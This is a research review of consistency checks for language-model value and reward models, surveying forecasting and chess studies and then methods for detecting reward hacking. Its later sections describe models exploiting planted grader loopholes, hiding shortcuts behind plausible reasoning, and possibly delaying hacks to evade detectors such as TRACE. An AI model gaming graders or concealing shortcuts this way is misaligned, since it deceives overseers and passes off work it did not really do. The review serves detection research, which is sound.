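The parity task tests what happens when values are much harder to learn at some positions than at others. At many positions, the chance of success depends on whether the number of 1s among certain earlier symbols is odd or even. Such parities are hard for neural networks to learn. Other positions reveal the latest parity, so the value is easy to predict there. A trained value model therefore gives little help when the search makes a choice, but it can detect a bad choice soon afterwards. The search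 with backtracking found successful sequences faster than a forward-only search, and its advantage grew with length. Auditors should report errors by position, because an average over all positions would hide these differences in the value model's accuracy.

Gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92 to 70. It made no clear difference to the types of test case, and the benefits generally required more computation.

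### Do cheap violations predict the errors that rollouts find?

None of these six studies compared consistency violations with value errors estimated from rollouts. Kazemnejad's group compared rollouts with explained variance, which takes little compute, but explained variance compares scores with final results and isn't a consistency check. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that consistency limits how far errors compound, but they didn't compare violations with value errors in trained models. Nikulkov didn't use rollouts to check the TCRM reward model that served as a value model in his training runs.

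Wang and colleagues collected almost enough data for such a test. They have the critic's scores and the sampled values at nine places in each answer. An auditor would also need the critic's scores partway along the sampled continuations, which can be computed without generating more text. The auditor could use those scores to calculate the Bellman error over each interval, then check whether prefixes with large Bellman errors also have large value errors. The two calculations should use separate continuations so that they don't share sampling noise.

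Some correlation is inevitable, because the Bellman error is the current value error minus the average value error at the next stage. If those two quantities vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the Bellman error and the current value error is

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

When errors at successive stages are unrelated, the correlation between the consistency check's result and the model's error is 0.71, so the check is a good guide to where the model is wrong. When the correlation between successive errors, ρ, is 0.9, that figure falls to 0.22. The check therefore works less well the longer errors persist as the text grows. An audit that samples continuations from several points in each answer can measure this persistence.

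## Consistency and accuracy in forecasting, medicine and chess

A rollout audit needs a policy that can finish the same prefix many times. Researchers can't rerun an election or a hospital stay, but once the outcome is known, they can check whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate.

### Belief entrenchment in language models

The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing each change in belief on the belief before it. He et al. computed it for six language models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all six.

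The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. Each run used either no system prompt, one telling the model to question its own view, or one telling it to argue only for what it already believed. There were 54 chain-of-thought setups and 54 debate setups, each covering more than 100 questions. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

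With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, 48 of them significantly. The table gives the published means for chain of thought and the means of the individual scores with their signs kept.

| Domain | Positive scores, chain of thought | Published mean, chain of thought | Signed mean, chain of thought | Signed mean, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
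| Opinions | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.086 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The published mean for paper review ignores minus signs, so it is higher than the signed mean. All three negative scores came from prompting the models to argue only for their existing beliefs, which should have produced the most entrenchment. This is possibly because the models argued for the same verdict on almost every paper. If they nearly always favored acceptance, low beliefs would rise the most, because high ones have little room to rise, and the slope would be negative.

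He et al. conclude from a regression over all domains that debate reduces entrenchment. This fits the forecasting results, where no debate score differs significantly from zero. In paper review, however, the mean score for debate is more than twice the signed mean for chain of thought.

These slopes describe single steps of reasoning. If the slope stayed at 0.037 per step, a belief that starts 0.2 above average would be about 0.29 above average after ten steps.

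The study's prompt asks the judge for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score describes how a reader's belief changes, which may not match how the model's own belief changes. A careful reader would expect a model that opens with arguments for "yes" to continue that way, and would discount the later arguments. If the reader is credulous, however, each step would make them more confident, and the slope would be positive even if the model's own belief never changed.

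The judge also sees all the steps at once. If later steps influence its early readings even slightly, that alone could produce slopes as large as the published means. Random error in the judge's readings lowers the slopes, so it can't explain the positive scores, but it can distort comparisons if the judge is noisier in some setups than in others. Readings by two people and three other language models had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with GPT-4o's. This agreement makes the readings more credible but doesn't rule out influence from later steps, because the other judges did the same task.

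### Entrenchment and forecasting errors

He et al. also compared the size of each setup's Martingale Score with its Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. In forecasting with chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above 0.25. The association remained in regressions that controlled for combinations of domain, reasoning method, model and prompt.

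This is direct evidence that violations can predict inaccuracy, but it is limited. Each data point is a whole setup, so the result doesn't show that the questions with the most predictable changes in belief had the worst forecasts. Chain-of-thought forecasting has only 18 setups, and all the forecasts were poor, so the pattern might not hold among good forecasters. In the debate setups for forecasting, no score was distinguishable from zero, and the differences in size between scores may be mostly sampling error.

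The paper is also inconsistent about how far the result extends. Its main text describes a positive association across all setups and mentions lower accuracy in paper review, but its limitations section says the study did not demonstrate the link for paper review, which it attributes to noise in conference decisions. Elsewhere, the paper claims to have shown that entrenchment causes errors in forecasting. The experiment varied the prompts, but a prompt that forbids a model to consider the other side could reduce accuracy in several ways, regardless of its effect on the slope.

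A simple calculation suggests that entrenchment alone would do little damage. Suppose the early beliefs are calibrated and reasoning only pushes them away from their average, without adding information. The Brier score then rises by

(slope)² × (variance of the early beliefs).

With a slope of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the increase is 0.00006 for one step and about 0.009 if the effect compounds over ten steps. A larger loss of accuracy would need another cause. Accuracy can even improve when the slope is positive, if the early beliefs were too cautious. In this study, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average.

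*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the Martingale Score and the movement test to language models that search a large set for the best candidate, seeing new results as they go. It corrects both measures for noise in the judge's readings and finds no entrenchment, even though the correction should make entrenchment easier to find, because noise makes the slope too low. The models seemed to discard most of their prior belief at the first update, and their later updates were better calibrated. This may not conflict with the earlier study, whose models received no new evidence while they reasoned. Although the newer models avoided entrenchment, none of them searched as well on average as the best statistical method.

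### People, baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied their movement test to three large sets of forecasts. Consistent forecasts should have a ratio close to 1.

| Forecaster | Events | Forecasts | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a baseball algorithm | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
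| Betfair, a betting market | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Volunteers with high excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. The authors calculate that random reporting error could explain the excess only if it had a standard deviation of about 0.13 around a belief of 0.5, which they consider implausible. The correlation between the two halves doesn't rule out reporting error, since some people may consistently report more noisily than others. The authors knew how every event had ended, but they did not test whether the volunteers with the most excess movement were the least accurate.

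Fangraphs estimates a team's chance of winning from the results of similar situations in past games. Its forecasts moved 7% too little, yet Augenblick and Rabin describe them as well calibrated. They illustrate how this can happen with someone who remembers only the latest piece of evidence. That person can be calibrated at every stage and still fail the test badly, as can a value model that reads only the latest tokens.

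Forgetting is a doubtful explanation for the baseball result, because it usually causes too much movement. The paper also suggests that the game may have changed since the algorithm's data was collected. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the forecasts will move too little, but they will also be miscalibrated. The forgetful forecaster is therefore the clearer example of being calibrated but inconsistent.

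Such a forecaster still makes errors, because anyone who kept the earlier forecasts could use them to improve on the latest one. Wilkinson and Ferro's stronger kind of calibration rules out these errors. They show how to test for it using only the revisions, even when each forecast is a full distribution over possible values. The tester draws a value at random from the later forecast and finds its percentile in the earlier one. Over many revisions, consistent forecasts give percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100.

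The betting market came closest to consistency. Excluding very small trades lowered its ratio from 1.05 to 1.01, although the ratio for American football remained at 1.16. But an average close to 1 can hide opposite errors, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in both a laboratory and real markets.

In the main part of their experiment, 500 people started from even odds and saw one clue that was right with a known probability. If S is the strength of the clue in log-odds, people responded on average as if it were

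0.88 × S^0.76.

A clue that is right 51% of the time gets almost twice the weight it should. One that is right 90% of the time should move a belief to 0.90 but moves it only to about 0.83. Overreaction changes to underreaction when clues are right 64% of the time.

Sports betting and options on the S&P 500 stock index followed the same pattern. Prices moved too much early on, when the outcome was far off and most news was weak, and too little close to the end, when news was more informative. In the options market, the excess disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. Anyone auditing a value model should therefore run the movement test separately on early and late parts of the text.

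### Falling risk estimates in intensive care

Foo and Chang tested medical risk estimates for drift in four sets of patient records, using statistical models that received more information at each of three stages. They repeated each analysis on 1,000 random splits of the data. Average drift was close to zero for breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The fourth set covered 2,359 admissions to intensive care. In that set, the estimated risk of death fell by an average of 0.035 when the model received laboratory results and by another 0.030 when it received details such as age and sex.

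The authors argue that this drift is not a sign of incoherence. They say the first model, which had only vital signs, couldn't identify low-risk patients and so gave nearly everyone a high risk, which later information corrected. But missing information doesn't explain why the estimates were too high on average. Only 8.6% of these patients died, so a well-calibrated model with little information would have given nearly everyone a risk of about 8.6%.

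The actual estimates were far higher. The paper reports the estimates' average distance from a treatment threshold of 0.091. Almost all the estimates at the first two stages were above that threshold, so the average estimated risk was about 0.44 at the first stage and 0.41 at the second. Further drift brought it to about 0.38. The total drift of 0.065 accounts for less than a fifth of the first model's average error.

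The Brier scores also show that the estimates were poor. They improved from 0.209 to 0.180 over the three stages, but assigning every patient a risk of 8.6% would have scored 0.079. The estimates were probably poor because training gave deaths as much total weight as survivals, which pulls the average estimate towards 0.5. The verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers had a similar fault.

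In this study, drift correctly indicated which of the four sets was worst calibrated and the direction of its error, but greatly understated the error's size. Most of the error was an offset common to all three stages, which only a comparison with actual deaths could reveal.

Small drift did not guarantee good estimates in the other data sets either. For diabetes, average drift was below 0.0001 at both transitions, yet adding the last group of measurements made the predictions slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.156 to 0.158. For breast cancer, the estimates at the first two stages were somewhat too moderate, a fault that can't be detected from average drift.

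Such errors are hard to detect in small samples like the heart disease data. Average drift was near zero, but risk estimates of around 0.6 tended to rise after imaging. Each test split had about 91 patients in ten risk groups, or about nine per group. Repeating the split 1,000 times doesn't add patients, so the pattern could be peculiar to the 303 people in the data.

### Chess positions before and after a move

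Chess engines, which play far better than people, were an early test of these ideas. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates a position on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They compared its evaluations before and after forced moves, where the player has only one legal option, and before and after the move that Leela itself recommended. Leela's evaluations are based on best play by both sides, so making the best move should barely change them. This rule compares a position's value with its value after the best next step, whereas the martingale condition uses the average value over possible next steps.

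The table gives the share of 400,000 positions in which the evaluation changed by more than each amount.

| Change in evaluation | Forced move | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 6.3% | 19.5% |
| More than 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Large failures were rare but serious. A change of 0.5 after a forced move means that at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate. The inconsistency revealed a blunder in this case, but the study doesn't report how many of the other failures did.

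Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so playing strength and consistency improved together within this one engine. Fluri and colleagues also found failures in Stockfish, another leading engine, and concluded that when engines differ in design, the stronger one by the usual measures isn't necessarily more consistent. They counted changes in either direction, so their figures don't show whether evaluations tended to rise or fall.

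The same team tested language models on questions about future events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and GPT-4 had large violations of this rule on 10.9% of questions, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. The gap was smaller for Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, with rates of 58.8% for GPT-4 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5.

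When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, large violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%. The model became slightly less consistent across wordings of the same question, and its consistency with Bayes' rule didn't improve. Passing one check after targeted prompting is therefore only weak evidence that a model will pass the others.

That study could not compare consistency with accuracy because the events had not yet happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) made the comparison and found a strong correlation between forecasters' average consistency and their Brier scores. Some of the checks that correlated strongly test conditional probabilities, using rules such as that the chance of A and B equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A. These checks are closely related to the martingale condition because they connect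 a forecast made now with one made after learning something.

This evidence that consistency can help rank forecasters is better than the Martingale Score study's. But here too each data point is a forecaster rather than a question, and a more capable model may be better at both forecasting and arithmetic with probabilities. According to the paper, a model's Brier score also depends partly on how recent its training data is.

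### Predictions that change without new evidence

A language model that continues a list of data is also forecasting. In 2024, Falck and colleagues gave models the results of 50 coin flips and had them generate more. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the predicted chance of heads should stay the same on average, however many flips the model adds.

Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a correct statistical model. GPT-4 was the main exception, and did worse than the much older GPT-3, possibly because it was later trained to follow instructions. Over 100 flips, more models departed from the range. The failures were clearer with two other kinds of data. Every model except GPT-3.5 drifted on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both models tested on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses drifted.

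The paper describes a practical risk for a drug company that has results for half the patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the apparent effect of the drug can depend on how many patients the model has already generated.

The study also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin fell as they saw more real flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B, which had done best on the consistency tests, came closest to the correct rate. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. This suggests a link between consistency and well-judged uncertainty, but the evidence comes from very few models.

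Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had models answer the same question many times in a row, with their earlier answers visible, and read the exact probability of each option from the model's output. With Llama 3.1 8B on a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers sampled separately from the same model removed most of the drift.

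The paper notes that stable averages don't prove that the probabilities are right, or even that they form a martingale. For example, a model that kept repeating its first answer would satisfy the martingale condition exactly, since each option would still be chosen as often as its original probability implied. But the model would become certain after one answer, even though that answer provided no new information.

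The team also fine-tuned models to reduce the early drift. This made the models' uncertainty better calibrated without reducing accuracy. The gain in calibration matters more than the fall in drift because the training targeted drift directly.

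## Whether consistency checks detect reward hacking

In reward hacking, a policy can exploit a mistake in the final score, for example by tampering with the test that grades its code. A search procedure can also exploit mistakes in the scores of unfinished answers, by continuing whichever prefixes the model overrates.

A consistency check is unlikely to catch a policy that exploits the final score. Once developers retrain the value model on the tampered results, it predicts them correctly and, as proved earlier, has no Bellman errors. A search that exploits intermediate scores should be easier to catch, because the check compares those scores with later ones. The score of an overrated prefix should start high and fall as the search continues from it.

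No published study appears to have compared Bellman errors or martingale violations with labeled cases of reward hacking. The available evidence comes from studies of search and from methods for detecting reward hacking in unfinished answers without these measures.

### How a search selects overrated prefixes

Suppose the next steps from some prefix have true chances of success that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A value model scores each step with an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 0.1. The search samples several next steps and keeps the one with the highest score. Half of the variance in the scores comes from error, so on average half of the amount by which the highest score exceeds 0.5 is also error.

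| Next steps sampled | Score of the step kept | Its true chance of success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

Searching over 50 sampled steps raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.66. But if the ordinary policy then writes one more step, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.66 on average, a Bellman error of +0.16. The average drift over randomly chosen prefixes would be zero, because the overrated and underrated ones cancel, but regressing the change in score on the current score would still reveal the problem, with a slope of −0.5.

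The fall may not appear in the scores that the search records. Suppose the search keeps the best of eight steps, then samples eight more from there, with the same spread and the same size of error. The new scores average 0.60, but the search keeps one that scores about 0.80. The recorded score therefore rises from 0.70 to 0.80, although the true chance is only 0.60 at the first prefix and 0.70 at the second.

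An auditor has to average over all eight candidates, including the seven that the search discarded, to see the fall. The search has already scored them, so this check needs almost no extra compute. The average over one group of eight has a standard error of 0.05. Pooled over 100 such prefixes, the average Bellman error would have a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect an overestimate of 0.10.

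All this assumes that the model makes an independent error at each prefix. But a model that overrates a confident tone will also overrate the next prefix, because the tone is still in the text. If 90% of the error carries over, the score in the eight-candidate example falls by only 0.01 at the next step. If all of it carries over, the score doesn't fall until the final score arrives.

### Searches guided by process reward models

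*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes a harsher case, in which some candidates are dead ends that can no longer lead to a right answer. The paper models each score as the true value plus a bounded bias and an independent, normally distributed error. A greedy search fails if any dead end outscores every viable candidate.

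Their theorem puts a lower limit on how often a dead end outscores every viable candidate. In outline, if every viable candidate's error is below some cutoff, a dead end wins when its own error exceeds that cutoff by more than the gap in value. For example, suppose the cutoff is zero and there is one viable candidate, whose value is two standard deviations of error above that of each dead end. The viable candidate's error is below zero half the time, and each dead end has a 2.3% chance of an error above two standard deviations. With seven dead ends, the search fails at least 7% of the time, and with 63 it fails at least 38% of the time. A greedy search can't recover from a dead end, so a 7% risk per step grows to 52% over ten steps.

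Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep several high-scoring prefixes that differ from one another. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary search with process reward models. A consistency check is best at detecting independent errors like those in the theorem. The paper separately treats errors shared by similar prefixes, which are also the most likely to persist as the text grows.

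Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the damage using language models with 7 billion parameters. They compared guided search with sampling complete answers, and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was right. On grade-school problems, search with a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one answer, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. On the hardest level of a competition set, search with a value model went from 7.0 points ahead to 23.9 behind.

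Some of that loss may come from reduced variety, since answers that continue the same few prefixes resemble one another. To find the cause, Yu and colleagues sampled 4 or 16 continuations from every candidate in their value-guided searches, and counted a candidate as valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the search had valid candidates at some step but discarded them all. An exact value model would almost never do this, because it would rank a prefix with some chance of success above one with none. The search was therefore keeping overrated prefixes, but Yu and colleagues don't report whether the scores of those prefixes later fell.

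Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, come closer to providing labeled examples of hacking. They labeled individual search steps as hacked if the steps were mathematically wrong but scored high. In one example, the process reward model gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The search went on to reach a wrong answer.

The team then looked for features of the reward model's internal activity that were stronger on hacked steps, and averaged each score over the typical range of those features. This raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on competition problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school ones. The scores of hacked steps fell by about 0.04 on average, so a step like the one above would still score well.

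Song and colleagues attribute reward hacking to features such as style, step length and stock phrases. Errors of that kind could easily persist from step to step, and a consistency check would then detect little. Their labeled steps could be used to test whether scores fall further after hacked steps than after sound steps with equally high scores, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. The backtracking search of Rohatgi and colleagues already responds to such falls by retreating more often from a prefix that scores higher than its continuations.

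### Cutting the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method for finding hacking in unfinished answers. The method is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. A model can hide the shortcut behind plausible reasoning, but it should be able to give its answer before most of that reasoning is written. The method therefore looks for early answers rather than falling scores.

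Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE) cuts a model's written reasoning at several points, such as 10% or 50% of its length, and forces the model to answer at each cut. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut and averages their rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. The area is 1 if the model earns the full reward at every cut, and 0.5 if the reward rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

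To test the method, the team trained models on tasks with planted loopholes:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The right answer appears, disguised as the problem's ID | Any negative answer earns the full reward |
| Code | A correct solution appears, with an instruction not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" earns the full reward |

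The labels came from counterfactual tests. For loopholes in the prompt, the team replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. For loopholes in the grader, the team regraded the same response with the loophole removed. A response counted as hacking if it earned the reward only because of the loophole.

TRACE also needs a threshold. The team assumed the model wasn't hacking before reinforcement learning, so they used its average TRACE score from that stage and flagged any response that scored higher.

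For comparison, larger language models read the reasoning and judged whether it showed signs of cheating. These text monitors had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that were hacking with the share of hacking responses that were flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on prompts that contained the answer, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the text monitor leveled off at about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitors performed especially poorly on the negative-answer loophole, because a model could reason normally and add a minus sign at the end. When only a quarter to a half of the training data had a loophole, TRACE still outperformed the monitors in mathematics and scored above 0.8.

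These tests were fairly favorable to TRACE. The honest examples in the comparison above included successful answers to prompts with no loophole, so a detector could do well partly by recognizing when the answer was available. The loopholes were also unusually easy to use. In a side experiment, the team disguised the hint as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12. Models took longer to learn this loophole, and the text monitor caught it more easily because the calculation appeared in the reasoning.

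The team also used TRACE scores to search the training data for a loophole. It split responses into two groups by TRACE score alone and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the loophole, an answer hidden in the problem's ID, but its instructions had helped by mentioning that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. Grouping responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead didn't reveal the loophole.

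### Why early certainty is consistent

A model that copies the answer from the prompt earns the full reward wherever TRACE cuts its reasoning, so its curve is 1 from start to finish, and the final reward is also 1. The curve satisfies the martingale condition exactly, because the expected next value always equals the current one. A value model that scored every one of these prefixes at 1 would be right, since the response is certain to earn the reward. TRACE flags the response because the curve is high too early compared with the model before training, not because the curve is inconsistent.

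Honest reasoning fails the check. Suppose an honest model solves a problem 80% of the time after full reasoning, but only 10% of the time if it has to answer at once. As it reasons, its accuracy on forced answers climbs predictably, from 0.1 to 0.8 on average. An auditor who treated the forced answers as forecasts would find Bellman errors adding up to −0.7 for the honest model and none for the copying model.

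Forcing an answer changes the policy. At the start of the problem, the honest model has a value of 0.8 under its usual policy of reasoning and then answering, but only 0.1 under a policy of answering immediately. The reasoning contributes the difference of 0.7. TRACE works because that contribution is close to zero for a model that already has the answer. An ordinary value model would give 0.8 for the honest model and 1 for the copying one, a much smaller contrast.

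In one set of tests, Wang, Joshi and colleagues kept only responses that had earned the reward, which makes the curve for honest responses rise even further.

TRACE can raise false alarms and miss real hacks. A model that has learned to keep writing after reaching the answer will score high on easy problems without hacking. Multiple-choice questions are also a problem because a model can often guess the answer from the options. One small model, given the "else" loophole in code, wrote no reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to truncate. If the original model was already hacking, the threshold will be too high and TRACE may miss hacks. The team expects that penalizing high TRACE scores during training would teach models to delay the hack until the end of the reasoning, but it didn't test this.

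### Comparing forced answers with the model's own final answer

TRACE needs a grader to score each forced answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the forced answers with the model's final answer. Self-commitment latency is the fraction of the reasoning the model has to write before at least four of five forced answers match its final one.

The team tested this on one model with 3 billion parameters, which answered each of 50 grade-school problems twice, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random normal run has a longer latency than a random hinted one, was 0.878. It rose to 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model got right both times, so the measure wasn't simply detecting wrong answers.

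Most hinted runs were fully committed from the first cut, so their curves were flat at 1, like those of the copying model in TRACE. The result again depends on the level of the curve early in the reasoning. The team had originally expected honest reasoning to show more backward movement as the model revised its guesses. To test this, the team used a measure closer to a consistency test, the share of the reasoning during which agreement with the final answer was falling. This measure distinguished the two kinds of run no better than chance, with an area of 0.520.

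That negative result isn't a fair test of the martingale condition. The analysis counted falls without checking whether they were predictable, and five answers per cut are enough to detect only large changes. Agreement with the final answer also has to end near 1 whatever the model does, because the target is the model's own final answer.

The labels are weaker than those in TRACE. A run counted as hinted if its prompt contained a hint, even if the model didn't use it, and no model had learned to hack through training. The model solved 40 of the 50 problems without help, so in many hinted runs it could have worked out the answer itself. Easy problems also cause false alarms, because a model that finds the answer right away will commit to it early without hacking. Shen and colleagues therefore treat early commitment as a reason to investigate, not as proof of hacking.

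### Step scores tied to the outcome

Developers would prefer scores that are hard to hack in the first place. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) claims that Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) makes process reward models more resistant to hacking because it ties each step's score to the final result.

CRM estimates h(t), the chance that step t is the one that puts the right answer out of reach, given that all earlier steps were sound. The score after t steps is

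S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). If two steps have risks of 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rewards are −0.105 and −0.223, which add up to the logarithm of 0.72.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems using only learned rewards, without checking its answers. With two other process reward models, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became very repetitive. Training with CRM stayed stable, and the resulting model solved 77.8% of the problems in a standard set, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the models trained with the other two. It also did better on five other sets.

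CRM may discourage repetition because its rewards are all zero or negative, rather than because they are linked to the outcome. An extra sentence can never raise the total. If a process reward model instead gives each acceptable step a positive score and training adds up the scores, ten repetitions of a step scored at 0.9 add 9 points, so training encourages the policy to repeat itself.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that edits video. Training added a fixed-weight process reward to the outcome reward, which scored the finished result. After the 30th update, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the process reward's weight to zero between the 20th and 30th updates mitigated the problem.

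Rewarding each step by the change in a score removes the incentive to pad an answer with extra steps, because the changes add up to the last score minus the first, however many steps there are. CRM does this with the logarithm of S(t). The changes add up this way whether or not the scores are consistent, so the protection comes from how training uses the scores. It is incomplete because the total still depends on the model's score for the finished answer, and a policy can gain reward by producing answers that the model scores too highly.

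One CRM experiment casts further doubt on the value of tying the score to the final result. Two parts of CRM's training do this, and a third uses labels for the first wrong step. When the model was trained without the third part and used to pick the best of several finished answers, accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128. With the step labels restored, it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. Accuracy that falls as candidates are added is the usual sign of a flawed score being exploited. The experiment tested selection, not reinforcement learning, but it suggests that the step labels contributed a great deal.

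CRM, the reward model that best resisted hacking in this experiment, would also fail a consistency check. Its score S(t) can fall or stay level but never rise, and such a score is a martingale only if it never changes. If the model learned its task perfectly, every right answer would end with a score of 1, so every prefix that can lead to a right answer would have to score 1 too. In the algebra example, A, B1 and B2 would all score 1, with Bellman errors of zero at A, +0.1 at B1 and +0.7 at B2. The paper describes S(t) both as the chance that the reasoning is sound so far and as the chance of eventual success, but only the second interpretation requires the scores to be consistent.

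### Comparing values before and after an update

Another defense uses value estimates to judge changes in the policy. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), before an agent learns from a new experience, it forecasts two versions of its future policy, one trained with the experience and one without. It scores both with a frozen copy of its current reward model and value function. The agent discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

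This method compares two policies under one fixed set of values, whereas a consistency check compares the scores of one policy at successive points in a sequence. In the team's box-moving game, the agent first learns to push a box upward. The next version adds a button at the bottom that pays 5 points, and the easiest way to keep pressing it also pushes the box down. Judged by the agent's existing values, the policy it would learn from this experience is worse than its current one, so it rejects the experience. In another version, pressing the button doesn't interfere with the box, and the agent accepts the experience.

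The unexpected 5 points would produce a large TD error in both versions, so a consistency check alone couldn't distinguish the hack from the harmless bonus. The method uses that kind of surprise only to decide when to forecast the two policies, which it does when the observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set amount. This saves computation.

The team proves that if the frozen estimate is within ε of every relevant policy's true return, accepting an experience can lower the forecast policy's true return by at most 2ε, since the two estimates can be wrong by ε in opposite directions. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses from many accepted experiences can still add up.

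In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks with planted bonuses, ordinary agents learned to hack the reward, while agents using the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needed a starting set of experiences free of hacking, which for the grid games came from versions with the exploit removed. Each check also requires training two copies of the agent for a while, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

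### Training runs with a known start of hacking

A direct test of consistency checks needs training runs in which researchers know when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes six such runs. In each, a language model scores answers against a written list of criteria (a rubric). The team added a second judge that gives a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a planted feature, such as self-praise. The policy learns from the combined score, but the log also records the clean score without the bonus.

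The team dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which two measures both exceeded their thresholds: the gap between the combined and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The table gives the starting steps for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions.

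| Planted preference | Instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| A particular format | 301 | No hacking |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Some of these dates are approximate. For the format preference, the thresholds gave dates anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

The runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has no value model, so researchers would have to add one. They could train it on answers from before the hacking began and then freeze it. Suppose the planted feature spreads from 10% of answers to 90% while the clean score stays the same. The average final score rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the frozen model's Bellman errors add up to −0.4 per answer. A genuine improvement of 0.4 would give the same total, so the test would have to include runs in which the policy improved without hacking. The models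 the team trained without the bonus could serve this purpose, and the two runs that never began hacking would also be useful controls.

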